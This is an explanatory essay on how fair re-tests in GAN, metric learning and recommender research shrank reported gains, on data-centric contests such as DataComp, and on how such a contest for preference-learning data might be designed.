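A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The paper that introduced GANs in 2014 proposed two losses, called minimax and non-saturating, and many others followed. WGAN, for example, drops the logarithms from the loss and keeps the discriminator's weights within a small range.

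In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses, including the original two. They used the same optimiser and network architecture for all seven, except that BEGAN needs a different kind of discriminator. For each loss, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings on each of four image datasets, then retrained the best one 50 times with different seeds. Repeating the study would take one processor almost seven years.

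The scores below are Fréchet Inception Distances (lower is better), which measure how far generated images are from real ones in the features an image classifier extracts.

| Loss | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Original, non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
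| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the losses can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and they found no evidence that any loss consistently beats the non-saturating one. Li cites this result as a parallel to the finding of no winner among 20 versions of DPO.

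The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. WGAN scored better than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets. The gap on MNIST is negligible, but the other three gaps are at least seven times the standard error expected from 50 runs of each. Luck in the search for settings could explain some of this, but hardly a gap of 13.7 on faces.

The retest did show that rankings of losses are unreliable. WGAN GP was the best loss on faces and the worst on digits. A worse loss could also beat a better one if its settings were searched more extensively. When the team chose a narrower range of settings on Fashion-MNIST and used it for the other datasets, the non-saturating loss performed well but WGAN did not. Someone with little time for tuning might therefore prefer the older non-saturating loss, even though WGAN can score better.

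### Thirteen years of losses for image search

Metric learning is closer to preference learning, because it often trains on pairs. A network learns to turn each image into a list of numbers so that images of the same thing are close together, which lets people search for similar images. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss, from the same year, only requires an image to be closer to a matching image than to a non-matching one, by some margin. Papers on newer losses often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

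*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 13 losses, one of them both with and without a method for choosing pairs. All were trained with the same pretrained network, image processing, batch size and optimiser. Each loss got 50 rounds of automatic tuning on validation data, then ten training runs with the best settings. The table shows, for some of the losses, how often the image nearest to a test image belonged to the same class.

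| Loss | Year | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained network) | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

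The contrastive loss scored highest on the bird dataset. On the car and product datasets, the best newer losses, CosFace and ArcFace, beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 points. These gains are real, since the confidence intervals are less than half a point either way, but they are far smaller than the published ones. Both newer losses came from face recognition research. Metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons, although nothing in the formulas is specific to faces.

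Musgrave and colleagues traced the inflated gains to several habits. Some papers used a better pretrained network than their rivals had. On bird images, switching from GoogleNet to ResNet50 added 7.6 points before any metric learning, more than the gap between the best and worst losses in the retest. Most papers had no validation set, so they tuned new methods on the test data. Many also copied low scores for the old losses from earlier papers instead of running those losses themselves. Some of these scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1.

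However, using identical settings for every loss can make one look worse than it is, as with SimPO's β. FastAP did badly with the standard batch of 32 images, but caught up with the other losses on the bird images when the team used batches of 256.

### Recommenders that lost to simple methods

Recommender systems suggest products, films or songs. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked for papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that used deep learning to pick a short list of items for each user. They found 18, but could get the code and data working for only seven.

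The researchers repeated the experiment from each new method's paper, with the same data and measures, and added simple older methods for comparison, such as recommending what similar users had liked. They tuned each older method with 35 trials and ran each new one with the best settings reported in its paper. They did not compare the new methods with one another.

Six of the seven new methods often did worse than simple methods. On one dataset, a network called CMN put a correct item in its top five for 42% of users, while recommending the most popular items to everyone did so for 54%. Another method, SpectralCF, seemed far ahead on film ratings, but the published test set contained too many popular films to be a random sample. On random splits, SpectralCF did no better than a list of the most popular films.

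The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple methods by 10–20%. On Netflix ratings, it had a small lead over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, on one measure and no lead on another. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, later extended the study to 26 papers and got the methods from 12 of them working. Older methods could beat 11 of those 12.

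Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress" and blame it mainly on how researchers choose and tune the methods they compare against. The problem spreads when a weak method becomes the standard comparison. Several later papers used neural collaborative filtering, a well-known 2017 method, as a baseline, even though simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and a linear model beat it on the other.

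### Did researchers change their habits?

Recommender research has the best record of what happened next. Its main conference, RecSys, opened a track for reproducibility studies in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reports that the track published 51 papers through 2025, including two in its first year and 22 in 2025.

Much of this growth came after the conference widened the track in 2023 to include datasets, software and surveys. Seven of the eight papers in the first three years retested a particular earlier paper, compared with only five of 14 in 2024. For 2026 the organisers narrowed the scope again, to retests and resources. Said and Bellogín credit the track with improving documentation, but found that its papers relied on the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field.

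In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) repeated the 2019 study on newer work, the most direct test of whether habits had changed. They took 13 papers from leading conferences and journals on systems that try to guess what a user wants to do. They got the code of five running, or 38%, almost the same share as in 2019. At least one older method consistently beat each of the five.

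The mistakes were familiar. Two papers fixed the size of the networks' internal representations at 64 for several or all of the methods they compared, although the best size differs between methods. One did so "for a fair comparison". One published dataset had a leak between the training and test data that affected 17,290 of its 23,566 users. These thirteen papers are a small sample from one branch of the field, but they show no sign of improvement.

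Metric learning researchers seem to treat the fairer procedure as an optional addition to their main experiments. *Deep Relational Metric Learning* (2021) tested its new method mainly with the usual procedure, which has no validation set. An appendix repeated some of the experiments with Musgrave and colleagues' procedure to make the results more credible. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) also has an appendix, called "Reality Check", with ten runs per loss and confidence intervals. It covers a few rival losses and leaves a retest of all the recent ones to others. These two papers may not be typical, but both were more careful than the papers that Musgrave and colleagues criticised.

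Similar problems turned up in neighbouring fields. In domain adaptation, for instance, researchers try to make a model work on a new kind of image for which they have no labels. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) compared what 49 papers said with what their code did. Of the six papers with public code that claimed to choose their settings without labels for the new images, five used those labels in their code.

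Research on GANs developed differently. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison beyond losses to other parts of the training recipe. *StudioGAN* (2022) then offered shared software that can rebuild 30 published GANs. It includes only four adversarial losses, alongside seven architectures and 12 forms of regularisation, and it still warned about unfair evaluation. By then diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, were replacing GANs for most image generation. This different algorithm ended the contest between GAN losses, though it too relied on very large datasets.

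### Contests that fix the model

In March 2021 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, began a campaign for what he called data-centric AI. He argued that the model was already good enough for many practical problems, and that teams should hold it fixed while they improved the data. In his best-known example, a system for finding defects in steel sheets started at 76.2% accuracy. Work on the model added nothing, while work on the data added 16.9 points. In his other two examples, solar panels and surface inspection, work on the data added 3.1 and 0.4 points. All three examples came from projects at Ng's own company, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

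A public contest that summer tested how much a model could improve through changes to its data alone. Entrants received roughly 3,000 images of handwritten Roman numerals, many of them messy or mislabelled, and could correct, remove or add images up to a limit of 10,000. The organisers then trained the same image classifier on each entry. The best of the 489 entrants raised accuracy from 64.4% to about 86.4%. Some of that gain came from having more images, and the organisers had deliberately chosen poor data, so the 22-point gain is a poor guide to what a team could achieve with a dataset already in reasonable condition.

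*DataPerf*, by Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022), turned the idea into a set of benchmarks for different data tasks. In one, entrants choose a small training set from a large pool. In another, they decide which suspicious labels to check first, and are scored on how many corrections it takes for a model to perform almost as well as it would with clean labels. Each task has its own measure, so DataPerf has no single overall gain. The label-checking task would suit preference data well, because it rewards finding mistakes with few checks.

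The largest contests concern pretraining. For *DataComp* (2023), Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues collected 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. Entrants filter this pool or bring their own data, and standard code trains CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The code processes the same number of examples whatever the dataset's size, repeating small datasets as needed. A larger dataset therefore doesn't lead to more training, whereas it may have when TuluDPO was compared with smaller preference datasets.

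At the largest scale, a model trained on the unfiltered pool reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. A model trained on the 1.4 billion pairs kept by the best filter reached 79.2%. OpenAI's original CLIP, with the same architecture and amount of training, had reached 75.5%.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) did the same for language models, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its best dataset produced a model that scored 64% on the MMLU exam, 6.6 points more than the previous best model with fully open data, and used 40% less computing to train. To filter the dataset, a small classifier selected text resembling instruction-following examples and popular explanations on Reddit. People's judgements of page quality were poor predictors of which pages would train a good model.

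These gains are much better evidence for data work than Ng's examples, because DataComp compares filters while holding almost everything else constant. But in both projects the main result came from a dataset the organisers built themselves, so the contest was perhaps less important than the shared pool and fixed code. Neither project varied the loss, so they can't show whether a better loss would have added as much.

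### A conference track for datasets

NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021, the same year Sambasivan and colleagues published their interviews about the low prestige of data work. NeurIPS said it created the track because datasets need their own guidelines for publication and review. The track has grown quickly since.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
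| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36 |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36 |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 33 |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 497 | 25 |

The first-year figures come from Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives the submissions since 2023 and suggests that growth is levelling off. The main track grew too, from 9,122 submissions in 2021, by Synced's count (2021), to about 21,600 in 2025. The Datasets and Benchmarks track grew faster, from about five submissions for every 100 in the main track to about nine.

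The track's status also rose. Its papers had separate proceedings in 2021 but have appeared in the main NeurIPS proceedings since 2022. In 2024 it accepted 25.3% of submissions and the main track accepted 25.8%, so a dataset paper was about as hard to get accepted as any other. The track, now called Evaluations & Datasets, kept this position in 2026, and NeurIPS publishes and presents its papers alongside those of the main track.

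Most of this growth has little to do with training data. NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers accepted to the track in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or an evaluation. A new test for language models adds to the track's growth, but developers are not supposed to train on it. However, NeurIPS now lists data curation and reinforcement learning environments among the track's subjects, which fits the needs of RLVR.

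Reviewers still find datasets hard to judge. The chairs note that a dataset is seldom technically wrong the way a method can be, so scores are close together and tend to be high. The chairs had senior reviewers rank the papers to separate them. In a survey after the 2025 decisions, a quarter of the 851 authors who replied said review quality needed to improve, and some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world usefulness. Of 155 reviewers, 11% had judged the paper without opening the data.

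NeurIPS also added an official track for retests in 2026, when it adopted the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which had run separately for years. The track's *MLRC 2026* page (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, very few for a conference of this size.

### How preference learning compares

Preference learning had the same conditions that produced illusory progress elsewhere. As in metric learning, researchers tried variants that were easy to test on a few shared datasets, often comparing them with weak versions of the old losses. SimPO's lead over IPO on Mistral 7B disappeared when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both. That lead resembles the gains that new metric learning losses showed over a triplet loss whose margin was ten times too large.

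In all of these fields, the reported gains were also larger than those measured in fair comparisons. Small differences remained in metric learning, as did the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on some preference tasks.

In metric learning, no one thoroughly compared newer losses with two 2006 losses until 2020. Preference learning researchers checked their methods sooner, publishing large comparisons of DPO's variants within three years of DPO. It is too early to say whether these comparisons will change what researchers do, and the recommender studies give reason to doubt it. Retests show reviewers what to ask for, but they have no effect unless reviewers ask for it.

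The data contests are harder to carry over to post-training. DataComp could start from an existing pool because the web is full of captioned images. Much of today's preference data consists of answers generated by models for that purpose. An entrant could use a stronger model to generate better answers or buy better judgements, so the contest would partly measure who had the best model or the most money.

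The value of a preference dataset also depends more on the model being trained than the value of a pretraining dataset does. In DataComp-LM, datasets that worked well for small models generally worked well for larger ones, so entrants could test ideas on small models. Preference pairs that help one model can harm another, so the winning dataset in a contest with one starting model might be useless for a different model.

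Scoring is another difficulty. Whether an image shows a given species of bird has a definite answer, but scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval depend on a judge model's preferences. Entrants would soon learn to collect pairs that teach whatever the judge rates highly, including long answers. New losses have this problem too, but a dataset can teach a particular style far more directly than a formula can.

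### Has anyone held such a contest for preference data?

No public contest appears to have fixed a preference loss and let entrants edit the preference pairs. A 2025 NeurIPS contest on data for reasoning about images fixed the model and the training procedure, but entrants supplied examples for SFT. PostTrainBench, which tests AI agents, lets them choose both the method and the data.

The closest substitute is the comparison of open datasets in *When Data is the Algorithm*, in which UltraMix performed best. But the same team built UltraMix and ran the tests, so nobody knows what dozens of competing teams would have achieved.

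The earlier contests and retests suggest how to run one:

- Give every entrant the same pool of prompts and answers, with a fixed budget for new labels. This would keep the contest from rewarding access to a stronger model.
- Fix the number of training examples processed, as DataComp does.
- Tune β and the learning rate separately for each entry, even though the rest of the training code stays fixed.
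- Train several starting models on each entry, including one that entrants haven't seen, and score them on hidden tests with right answers as well as on chat.

On-policy data needs one more change, because the model has to write the answers during training. Entrants could submit prompts and a program that labels the model's answers, instead of finished pairs. The organisers would then train on each entry with the same loss.

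This would be affordable, since DPO runs on small models are short. Pretraining contests cost far more per entry at their larger scales. The organisers could also run each loss on the leading datasets afterwards, providing many of the combinations of loss and data that researchers have lacked.

Even a well-run contest would leave out the data that companies keep private. DataComp also lacked the images used to train CLIP, which OpenAI never released. But OpenAI did release the model, so outsiders could see that their own models had overtaken it. Outsiders can't make that comparison with the strongest chatbots, because the companies don't release the starting models and each assistant is the product of many stages of training.
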